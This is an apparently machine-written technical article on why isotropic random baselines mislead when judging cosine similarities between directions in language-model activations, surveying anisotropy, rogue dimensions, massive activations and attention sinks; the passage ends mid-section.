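# Random baselines for directions in language-model activations: why isotropic nulls mislead and what to use instead

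## What does it mean to compare a direction with a random one?

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers look for directions in the space of those lists, such as one that tracks honesty or one that makes the model refuse requests. Almost any search will return a direction, so researchers usually judge whether it is special by comparing it with random ones, drawn from a distribution in which every direction is equally likely.

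Suppose two concept directions have a cosine similarity, a measure of agreement that runs from −1 to 1, of 0.3. They come from a model whose activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, the width of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026). How much this similarity shows depends on the cosine that two unrelated directions would have. The same is true of a result in *From Stories to Features* (2026), where Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues built 1,036 concept vectors and suspected that the component most of them share has to do with good versus bad. As an outside check, they built a separate direction from Amazon reviews by comparing five-star reviews with one-star reviews. Its cosine similarity with the average concept vector was about 0.3 in the model's middle layers, which they took as support.

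### Activations and the directions in them

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls what flows between the layers the "residual stream". Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In what follows, "activation" usually means the residual stream vector for one token at one layer. This vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

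A direction is a vector in activation space considered without its length. The simplest way to estimate one is the difference of means. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model write matched stories about a concept and its opposite, a thousand on each side, ran another model on them, and subtracted the average activation on one set from the average on the other. The estimate is poor when there is little data. Two vectors for the same concept, each computed from eight stories per side, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, while vectors from two halves of the full set had a cosine above 0.99. A cosine of 0.3 between two eight-story vectors could therefore come from underlying directions with a cosine of about 0.7.

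A probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, and its weights form a direction. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained a probe at each layer to predict whether a model's written reasoning would acknowledge a hint planted in the question. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained without labels to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary, and each dictionary vector is a candidate direction. Researchers commonly project activations onto a direction to measure how strongly a concept is present, or steer the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations.

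### Cosine, covariance and the participation ratio

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means that two directions point the same way, 0 means that they are at right angles, and 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. Cosine measures only geometry, so a value near zero doesn't prove that two directions affect behaviour differently. Nguyen and colleagues also built steering vectors by direct optimisation, and these changed behaviour about as much as their difference-of-means vectors did, even though the two kinds were almost exactly at right angles (cosines within ±0.04).

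Defining chance also requires describing the whole cloud of activations. Its mean μ is the average activation. Its covariance matrix Σ is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over activations x, which shows how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular axes along which the activations' coordinates are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its axis. A cloud is isotropic if it spreads equally in all directions around the origin, which requires a mean of zero and equal eigenvalues. Otherwise it is anisotropic.

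The participation ratio (PR) condenses the eigenvalues into one effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If three eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If they are 1, 0 and 0, it is 1. If they are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variance lies on one axis even though the cloud extends along all three. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "softer" version of a matrix's rank, and the ratio can never exceed that rank.

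Two cautions apply when reading it. A low ratio does not mean that the remaining dimensions are empty. Scherbakov and colleagues computed a ratio of 10.3 for their 1,036 concept vectors, yet needed 46 axes to account for 90% of the total. And because the covariance is taken around the mean, the ratio carries no information about the mean itself, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out. A cloud could have a high ratio and still sit far from the origin. (Scherbakov and colleagues also apply the same formula to the coordinates of a single vector, where it measures how many coordinates the vector uses. That is a different quantity.)

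### What a null distribution is for

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks. It also reports its own experiment, in which a probe on the activations of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some accuracy, even though the model was untrained and its weights were random.

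An accuracy or a cosine therefore needs a comparison. A null distribution, or null, is the set of values that a statistic takes when the claimed structure is absent. *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) reports each result as a standardised excess, which is the observed value minus the null's mean, divided by the null's standard deviation. By convention, the paper counts values beyond about 3 as evidence.

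When no formula gives the null distribution, researchers simulate it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) tested a steering vector against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the model Qwen3-14B. It compared the vector with 320 random directions, each scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by nearly the same amount as the real vector. The real vector moved the behaviour score by 4.23 on average, while 95% of the random directions stayed below 2.35 and none reached 4.23. If k of B random draws match or beat the observed value, the usual estimate of the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), which here is 1/321, or about 0.003.

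### Two random directions in d dimensions

No simulation is necessary for cosines. Let u and v be independent random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, each equally likely to point in any direction. Their cosine is the dot product u·v.

The cosine between a fixed direction u and a random unit vector v has mean zero, because v and −v are equally likely and give opposite cosines. To find its variance, we can rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one. This changes neither the cosine nor the distribution of v, and the cosine is now v₁, the first coordinate of v. The squared coordinates of v add up to 1 and all d coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Since the mean is zero, the cosine has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d.

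The formula still holds if only v is random and u is a fixed concept vector. Luo and colleagues' draws confirm this for Qwen3-14B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. The cosines between their random directions and the real steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.0141, and 1/√d is 0.0140. The distribution of v also doesn't have to be perfectly uniform over the sphere. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) derives the same variance from the weaker condition that swapping coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the distribution unchanged.

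| Dimensions d | Standard deviation 1/√d | Typical departure from 90° | A cosine of 0.3, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.051 | 2.9° | 5.9 |
| 2,560 | 0.0198 | 1.1° | 15.2 |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.9° | 19.2 |
| 5,120 | 0.0140 | 0.8° | 21.5 |

So in 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero. At this width the null is very close to a bell curve, and the probability of a cosine beyond ±0.3 is below 10⁻⁸³. As the model gets wider, the same cosine lies more standard deviations from zero, whatever the two directions mean. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) puts precise limits on the folklore that random vectors in high dimensions are "almost always nearly orthogonal to each other".

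Searching through many pairs does not explain the result either. Scherbakov and colleagues' 1,036 vectors form 536,130 pairs. If the vectors were isotropic in 4,096 dimensions, the chance of finding any pair beyond ±0.09 would be under 1%. Correcting for the number of tests removes the salmon's apparent brain activity, but a cosine of 0.3 would survive any such correction. If the figure of 19 standard deviations is misleading, the problem must therefore be the null itself.

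### Why researchers reach for this null

The isotropic null uses random directions drawn from a Gaussian with identity covariance. Each direction is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, divided by its length. Sampling requires no model activations, and the null distribution of cosines has a closed form that depends only on d.

The spread of cosines between random directions is a convenient baseline for judging whether two directions align. Nguyen and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 and note that any cosine beyond 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. That is true at 4,096 dimensions, but at 2,560, the narrow end of their range, 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations. By this measure, three of their four steering vectors for Gemma-3 12B clearly align, with pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on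 Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) applies the same idea to subspaces, using the average angle between random subspaces, 88.7 degrees, as its baseline.

Steering experiments use the same null for effects on behaviour, and Luo and colleagues call this kind of control the standard evidence that a steering effect is specific to its concept. Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B along safety concepts during a jailbreak attack, a prompt designed to defeat its refusals. At full strength, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, compared with 0.377 under Gaussian random directions. The gap is wide, but they drew only three random directions, so the p-value cannot be below 1/4.

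The isotropic null also seems to have theoretical support, but the theory doesn't justify it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argued that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, gives a model that behaves identically. On that view no coordinate should be special, and a feature might as well point in a random direction. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that trained models break this expectation. Even if it held, a cloud of activations could still be long in one direction and thin in all the others, and it would keep that shape in every basis because rotation does not change the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix.

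### The assumption inside it

The derivation's only substantive assumption is that a direction without the claimed meaning is equally likely to point anywhere. The 19 standard deviations are evidence only against that assumption. Two concept vectors come from the same model, and often from similar texts and the same averaging procedure. Any of these could make them agree even if they don't share a concept. Luo and colleagues write that isotropic directions preserve "nothing but scale", and Quigley calls an excess over the isotropic null, taken alone, "weak evidence".

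One can also use the model's own activations to build a direction that carries no concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) does this with "pseudo-concepts", vectors computed from 90 texts drawn at random. The cosine between a real concept's vectors at two neighbouring layers was 0.88 to 0.90, which would be overwhelmingly significant under the isotropic null, but the pseudo-concepts gave the same values. High agreement between neighbouring layers is a property of the residual stream that the isotropic null does not account for.

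Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors pose the same problem within a single layer. In Qwen3-8B, which also has 4,096 dimensions, the median cosine between their vector for warmth versus coldness and their other 1,035 vectors was 0.163. That is more than ten isotropic standard deviations, so at least half of the concepts would count as significantly related to warmth. They may be related, since the researchers chose every concept for its bearing on AI safety and many contrast something good with something bad, but vectors from this model may also tend to be similar whatever concepts they represent.

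The 1/√d formula for chance can separate these readings only if the space is isotropic, and real activations are not. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured cosines between the vectors that adjacent layers of a 4,096-dimensional Llama model add to the residual stream for different tokens. Their standard deviation was 0.033, which is about twice 1/√d and matches what the formula would give for a space of roughly 940 dimensions. Whether a cosine of 0.3 is a finding depends on the standard deviation of cosines between concept directions.

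## How far from isotropic are real activations?

Papers use "anisotropy" for at least three different things. Activations may have a large mean, so that they sit to one side of the origin. A few coordinates, called rogue dimensions, may have a mean or variance so large that they dominate cosine similarity. Or most of the variance may lie in a few directions, which need not line up with any coordinate. Each of these changes the cosines expected by chance, and correcting for one can leave the others in place.

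### Three departures in a small example

Each point in the clouds compared here has 1,000 coordinates. In the isotropic cloud, every coordinate is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each of the other clouds differs from the isotropic one in one way.

| Cloud | Average cosine | Participation ratio | Role of the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 | 1,000 | None |
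| Every coordinate has mean 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | None |
| One coordinate has mean 31.6 | 0.5 | 1,000 | Supplies nearly all of the average cosine |
| One coordinate has standard deviation 10 | 0 | 110 | Supplies 91% of the variation in cosine |
| All variance lies evenly in ten directions, each mixing all coordinates | 0 | 10 | None |

In high dimensions, the average cosine between two points is roughly ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + total variance). The second and third clouds both have ‖μ‖² = 1,000 and a total variance of 1,000, so their average cosine is about 0.5. Their participation ratios are also equal, but deleting one coordinate would remove the mean in the third cloud and barely change it in the second.

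In the fourth cloud, the large coordinate has a variance of 100, only 9% of the total of 1,099, yet it accounts for most of the variance in dot products. The dot product of two independent points has a variance equal to the sum of the squared coordinate variances, which here is 100² + 999 = 10,999, and the large coordinate contributes 10,000 of that. A rogue dimension must change the mean or the covariance, since a coordinate is itself a direction, but it can occur without a common mean and with 91% of the variance still evenly spread.

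### What the early measurements found

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured anisotropy in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, early models that give the same word a different vector in each context. The measure was the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different contexts, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed equally in all directions. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also became more anisotropic in higher layers, with exceptions such as BERT's final layer, which was less anisotropic than the one before it.

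This matters for any claim that rests on a high cosine. Suppose that a word's vectors in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, the context would seem to make little difference. If random words average 0.99, the word's own occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a baseline, computed separately for each layer:

adjusted similarity = average cosine within the word − average cosine between random words

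In the example, this gives −0.04. After the correction, words from the same sentence were no more alike in GPT-2 than random words. The baseline comes from the model's own activations and requires no assumption about their distribution.

Subtracting the baseline has a weakness: it does not adjust the scale. The adjusted score can reach 0.4 when the baseline is 0.6, but only 0.01 when the baseline is 0.99. Ethayarajh concluded that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific because adjusted similarity there is close to zero, but the baseline in that layer is so near 1 that the adjusted score could not have been high.

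Two years later, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high averages. Cosine is a sum over coordinates, so one can split it exactly:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Each term is one coordinate's contribution. These terms were averaged over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, in four transformers with 768 coordinates each and in the older Word2Vec and GloVe embeddings, which give each word a single fixed vector.

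A coordinate can account for much of the average cosine similarity without affecting how pairs rank by similarity, because a large constant value adds about the same amount to every cosine. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that contributed most to the average, recomputed every cosine, and measured how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained (r²).

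| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² after removing one | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
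| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 | 0.993 |

In layer 11 of BERT, cosines computed from 767 of the 768 coordinates barely predict those computed from all of them. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate contributes three quarters of the average cosine, but removing it changes the pattern of similarities only modestly. After two more coordinates are removed, the similarities no longer follow the original pattern. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the other coordinates averaged −0.084.

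Timkey and van Schijndel concluded that anisotropy comes from a few coordinates and is not a property of the whole space. The removal test supports the claim that a few coordinates control cosine similarity in these layers. The shares alone don't prove that the rest of the space is isotropic, because a huge coordinate also lengthens the vectors, which shrinks every other coordinate's contribution. If every coordinate in the small example had mean 1 except for one with mean 100, that coordinate would supply 91% of the average cosine. Deleting it would still leave an average cosine of 0.5 across the remaining 999 coordinates.

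### Average cosine and offset in newer models

The average cosine between random activations is still high in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured it in 21 base models from five families, using sentences in ten languages. At the layers where the models' languages overlapped most, it ranged from 0.86 in BLOOM-560M to 0.99 in several models, including Qwen3-8B.

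Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found a wider range in twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters (six base models and their instruction-tuned versions). The average was 0.491 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, 0.627 in Llama 3.2 3B, 0.848 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Larger models tended to have lower averages (rank correlation −0.88).

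These figures are not strictly comparable. Jeong used a different layer in each model, chosen because it best separated a set of emotion vectors. The activations came from the last token of each of twenty short sentences. In the published examples that token is a full stop, and Timkey and van Schijndel had found that rogue dimensions are especially sensitive to full stops, so more varied text might give lower values. The Gemma base model also became numerically unstable in its deeper half at 16-bit precision, and Jeong could not rule out that precision contributed to that model's extreme figure.

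A more direct way to see the common mean is to compare the distance of the activations' centre from the origin with their spread around that centre. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, took the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a model's vocabulary and averaged each token's activations over all its occurrences. They then measured how far these token averages lie from their common centre, as a fraction of the centre's distance from the origin.

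In GPT-2 the ratio stayed near 0.8 through most of the network and fell to 0.30 after the last layer, while the centre's distance from the origin grew from 35 to 379 units. In Gemma-2 2B the ratio began at 3.07, so the cloud was much larger than its offset. It fell past 1.1 around layers 4 to 7 and stayed between 0.61 and 0.75 from layer 12 on.

The formula from the small example converts each ratio r into an expected average cosine of about 1/(1 + r²). For GPT-2 this gives about 0.6 in the middle layers and 0.92 at the end, close to the direct measurements by Ethayarajh and by Timkey and van Schijndel. For Gemma-2 it gives 0.10 at the input and roughly 0.64 to 0.73 in the second half. The agreement for GPT-2 suggests that the offset alone is large enough to account for most of that model's average cosine, but the support is only rough because averages over a token's occurrences vary less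 than individual activations do.

### Extreme coordinates and extreme tokens

Rogue dimensions also persist. Adler and colleagues counted the coordinates whose typical size across the token averages was more than 15 times the layer's median in at least one layer. They found 10 of 768 in GPT-2, 25 of 2,304 in Gemma-2 2B, 10 of 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B. These are 0.3% to 1.3% of each model's coordinates, and the share shows no steady trend with model width.

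The absolute size of these very large activations varies far more than their number. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran 24 models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens. The largest value anywhere in the model was in the hundreds for Qwen3.5 models and about 700,000 for the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B. One of the Qwen3.5 models also has 27 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the gap. Models that route each token through only some of their parameters had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. In the Ling-mini family, the peak grew as training continued.

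A massive activation is commonly defined as a value that exceeds 100 and is more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates for the same token. Twenty of the 24 models had at least one. Qwen2.5-1.5B had none, even though its largest value was 7,968, because the other coordinates for that token were also fairly large.

The largest activation values also vary by layer, and the pattern depends on the model family. Chen and colleagues found that these values jump in early or middle layers of Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS and then stay high, while in Gemma and Qwen3.5 they grow gradually and often peak late. A measurement from one layer of one family is therefore a poor guide to other layers or families.

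Token position also makes a large difference. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between tokens in the first position, compared with 0.623 and 0.564 between tokens elsewhere. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) warns that massive activations at the first position can distort any measurement that pools tokens.

A few tokens with extreme values can dominate the covariance. Suppose an isotropic cloud has 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1, and one token in 1,000 is given a value of 10,000 in one coordinate. That coordinate's variance rises to about 100,000, which is 96% of the total, and the participation ratio falls from 4,096 to about 1.1. The average cosine between random tokens stays near zero because almost every pair consists of two ordinary tokens. Keeping or dropping the first token can therefore greatly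 change the measured covariance.

### Which vectors, and which pairs?

Measurements on one part of a model don't carry over to another. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* reports that, in a Llama model, the vectors a single layer adds to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of 4,096 dimensions. The average cosine between the vector one layer adds for one token and the vector an adjacent layer adds for a different token is −0.004. The added vectors are therefore anisotropic because their variance is uneven across directions, but adjacent layers don't push all tokens in the same direction.

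Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report the most extreme recent figure, measured outside the residual stream. They extracted the final states of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, which reads text by updating a running state instead of attending back to earlier tokens. The average cosine between states from different sentences was 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. The first coordinates of the states for sentences about a cat and about quantum entanglement differed only in the third or fourth decimal place.

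The same model gave very different figures for another read-out. When Wagh and Singh averaged the model's output vectors over each sentence, ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.453, while pairs from a standard sentence-similarity test had 0.9966. Part of this gap may arise because such tests include many near-paraphrases, but a model's anisotropy still has no single value.

Vectors that point in nearly the same direction can still carry information. A classifier trained on the final Mamba states reached 79% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, so the small differences outside the shared component were enough for that task. On a test of grammatical acceptability, however, a classifier trained on the same kind of state assigned every sentence to the same class, which Wagh and Singh attribute to the anisotropy.

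### Why one summary number is not enough

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, argued against using the average cosine to measure isotropy. They sampled points from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with identity covariance and moved its mean away from the origin. The variance stayed equal in every direction, but the average cosine rose towards 1. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine to about zero, however uneven the variance is. This is a practical concern because the entries of GPT-2's mean vector ranged from −32 to 198.

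Their alternative, IsoScore, uses only the covariance. It rotates the data onto their principal axes, rescales the list of variances to a standard length, and measures the distance from that list to a list of ones. A final transformation puts the result between 0, for a line, and 1, for equal variance in all directions. Working through the algebra gives a simple result for n dimensions:

IsoScore = (PR − 1) / (n − 1)

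IsoScore is thus the participation ratio on a different scale, so reporting both adds no information. Rudman and colleagues found scores below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT. With 768 coordinates, that means a participation ratio below about 139. They found no significant decline in scores from early to late layers, although earlier work using average cosine similarity had reported that deeper layers were more anisotropic.

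Defining isotropy by the covariance alone is reasonable for questions about how evenly a model uses its dimensions. The definition is too narrow for judging cosines between activations, because moving the origin changes the cosines but not the covariance.

Models with the same average cosine can differ greatly in how their variance is spread across directions. Holmström and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but capturing 98% of the variance takes 3,477 principal components (the axes of greatest variance) in OPT and only 2 in Qwen. Massive activations may partly explain Qwen's figure, since Chen and colleagues recorded a peak of 17,664 in that model.

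The remaining 2% of the variance also carries information. At the layers where two components sufficed, Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify the language of the text. Probes restricted to the two main components performed at chance, while probes on everything else reached 96% to 99% accuracy.

The measures can also imply opposite trends in isotropy with depth. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained new models of GPT-2's smallest size and found a participation ratio of about ten in the middle of the network, rising to seventy or more at the final layer. By that measure, activations are most evenly spread at the final layer, but the original GPT-2's average cosine is also highest there, which indicates low isotropy. The two results come from different training runs, so the contrast is only suggestive.

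Two measures of dimension can disagree within the same model. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) compared a global measure, based on the whole covariance, with a local one, based on the distances between each point and its nearest neighbours. The local dimension fell with depth in five of seven models while the global one rose. In one setting, whether the text concerned the near or distant future explained about four fifths of the variation in the participation ratio, a covariance-based measure of dimension, so the choice of texts can matter more than the choice of layer.

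Centring the data can matter even more. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* notes that the mean direction dominates the spectrum of uncentred data. In the small example, the cloud in which every coordinate has mean 1 has a participation ratio of 1,000 when centred. Without centring, the mean produces one very large eigenvalue and the ratio drops to 4.

Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting at least the average cosine and an effective dimension alongside any geometric result. Those two figures don't distinguish a common mean spread over all coordinates from one that sits in a single coordinate, so the largest coordinate's share is worth reporting too. Which figure matters most depends on the vectors being tested. The common mean cancels in a difference-of-means vector, so a model's average cosine of 0.99 doesn't imply that its concept vectors will be similar, but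 having most of the variance in a few directions could make them similar.

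## Why do activations take this shape, and is it only a nuisance?

A null distribution should include everything that could produce agreement without the claimed structure. If a large common mean is a by-product of training and carries no information about the text, agreement due to that mean is not evidence of a shared concept. In that case, a researcher can build the mean into the null or subtract it from the data. But if a dominant direction encodes something the model uses, removing it could also remove the structure being tested.

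Researchers usually cite token frequency and self-attention to explain the common mean, the Adam optimiser to explain why outliers line up with coordinates, and attention sinks to explain massive activations.

### Token frequency

A language model predicts a token by comparing the current activation with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each training update moves the correct token's vector towards the activation and the other vectors away from it. For common tokens, which are often correct, these updates partly balance. The vectors for rare tokens are almost always pushed away. Because activations share a component, these pushes add up, and the vectors for rare tokens end up clustered together regardless of the tokens' meanings.

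*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) tested the frequency account by changing the training signal. A small eight-layer model was trained on about 10 million tokens, with part of each update shared among tokens with similar grammatical roles, so rare words benefited from updates meant for common ones. The average cosine between random tokens fell, and the model's frequency bias fell too. Frequency bias is how much better the model does on a grammar test when the correct sentence has the more common words. These results support the frequency account, but the method also teaches the model about grammar, which could change the geometry by itself.

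Frequency also affects how much a token's vector moves. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token embeddings across training checkpoints in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. The vectors of more common tokens tended to stay closer to their average positions. The correlation between frequency and movement was about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, but only −0.2 and 0.1 in two EuroBERT models, whose training data balance several languages.

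### Self-attention and a shared drift

Rare tokens aren't the whole cause, because models that read characters or bytes are also anisotropic. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) reports high average cosines in at least one layer of every such model tested. It also reports an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model tested, so language isn't necessary either.

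Their alternative starts from how attention works. Each token produces a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Godey and colleagues took an untrained transformer block and added the same random vector to all its inputs. As that vector grew, attention became sharper, meaning more weight fell on a few tokens. In checkpoints from a BERT model's training, they found that the mean query and mean key drifted along a shared line, in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in late ones, while attention grew sharper.

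The alignment of the two means can't produce the sharpening by itself, as splitting the score shows:

qᵢ·kⱼ = qᵢ·k̄ + qᵢ·(kⱼ − k̄)

Here k̄ is the mean key. The first term is the same for every key that token i can attend to, so it cancels in the softmax. A large mean query can still sharpen attention through the second term, because it magnifies the differences between keys in the same way for every token. The order of cause and effect also remains open. Godey and colleagues allow that training may favour sharp attention first and that the drift follows.

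The word "inherent" in their title is too strong, since two of their own vision transformers, MiT and ViT, had low average cosines. Machina and Mercer (2024) argued in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia language models have isotropic embedding spaces. Pythia models still develop massive activations, which McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) traced in versions of up to 6.9 billion parameters in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. The two findings are compatible because an extreme value on one token barely changes an average over random pairs.

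### Why outliers line up with coordinates

Nothing in the architecture should make large values sit on single coordinates, so Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause. They measured outliers with kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when a few values are extreme. They first replaced the model's normalisation step with one that treats all directions alike, and the outliers remained. They then rotated the weights of a trained model. Its loss hardly changed, so rounding error is an unlikely cause.

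The most informative experiment used new models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, kurtosis in the stream was almost exactly 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates used inside the layers. When every read and write had a different rotation, the outliers nearly vanished in those coordinates too. Both models performed as well as the original.

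That left the optimiser as the main candidate cause. Adam divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's own gradient size, so its behaviour depends on the coordinate system used to store the weights. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, but later evidence supports this explanation. *S2D* (2026) cites work in which models trained with Adam reached an excess kurtosis above 100, while models trained with plain gradient descent stayed far lower. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradients maintaining the large coordinates in Pythia-410m were about a hundred times too weak to withstand weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights during training, but that Adam's rescaling made them strong enough.

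Chance largely determines which coordinates become outliers. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410m runs that differed only in random seed, and the runs had none of their top three coordinates in common.

The rotation experiments explain less about the variance. A random rotation brings kurtosis close to 3 no matter how unevenly the variance is spread, so we can't tell from a kurtosis of 3 whether the rotated models still had most of their variance in a few directions.

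### How a massive activation forms

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. The attention weights in each head (one of several attention units in a layer) must sum to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when none contains useful information for that head. Much of that weight usually goes to the first token, since every later token can attend to it.

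Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how such a token acquires its extreme values. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns it towards a particular trigger direction s. One or two early feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, then amplify whatever lies along s. In an affected coordinate, the block's output is roughly

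output ≈ λ(s·h)²

where h is the normalised input and λ is unusually large. Doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, which explains why they spike together and in almost fixed proportions. In seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of vocabulary items produced a massive activation when placed first.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) located the jump at layer 7 of Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. RMSNorm divides an activation by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. At layer 7, this first enlarges the first token's activation more than the others, and the feed-forward block then does most of the amplification. Shi and colleagues describe a single such layer in every model, but Sun and colleagues found that two blocks contribute in Qwen2.5-7B.

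The extreme values persist because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues found that middle blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks cancel the extreme values by adding values of similar size and opposite sign.

Normalisation turns these values into a signal that attention heads can use. Suppose an activation has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 3,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. Ignoring its learned factors, RMSNorm reduces the large coordinate to about 64 and the others to about 0.02. It would leave an ordinary token whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 unchanged. For the token with the large coordinate, normalisation removes almost everything specific to the prompt, leaving nearly the same vector each time. The token's keys are therefore nearly constant, and a head can learn queries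 that match them.

The order in which massive activations and the sink appear fits this account. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

### Removing massive activations but keeping sinks

Normalisation discards overall size, so why would training make the values so large? Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the answer in the backward pass, which carries the training signal from the loss to earlier layers. If later tokens t attend to token s with weights a_ts, the gradient reaching that token's value vector (the content that attention copies from it) is

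∇v_s = Σₜ a_ts gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at token t's attention output. A sink collects gradients from many tokens, typically 10 to 100 times as much as other early tokens receive. Passing back through RMSNorm divides the gradient by roughly the activation's root-mean-square size, so a very large activation damps the excess.

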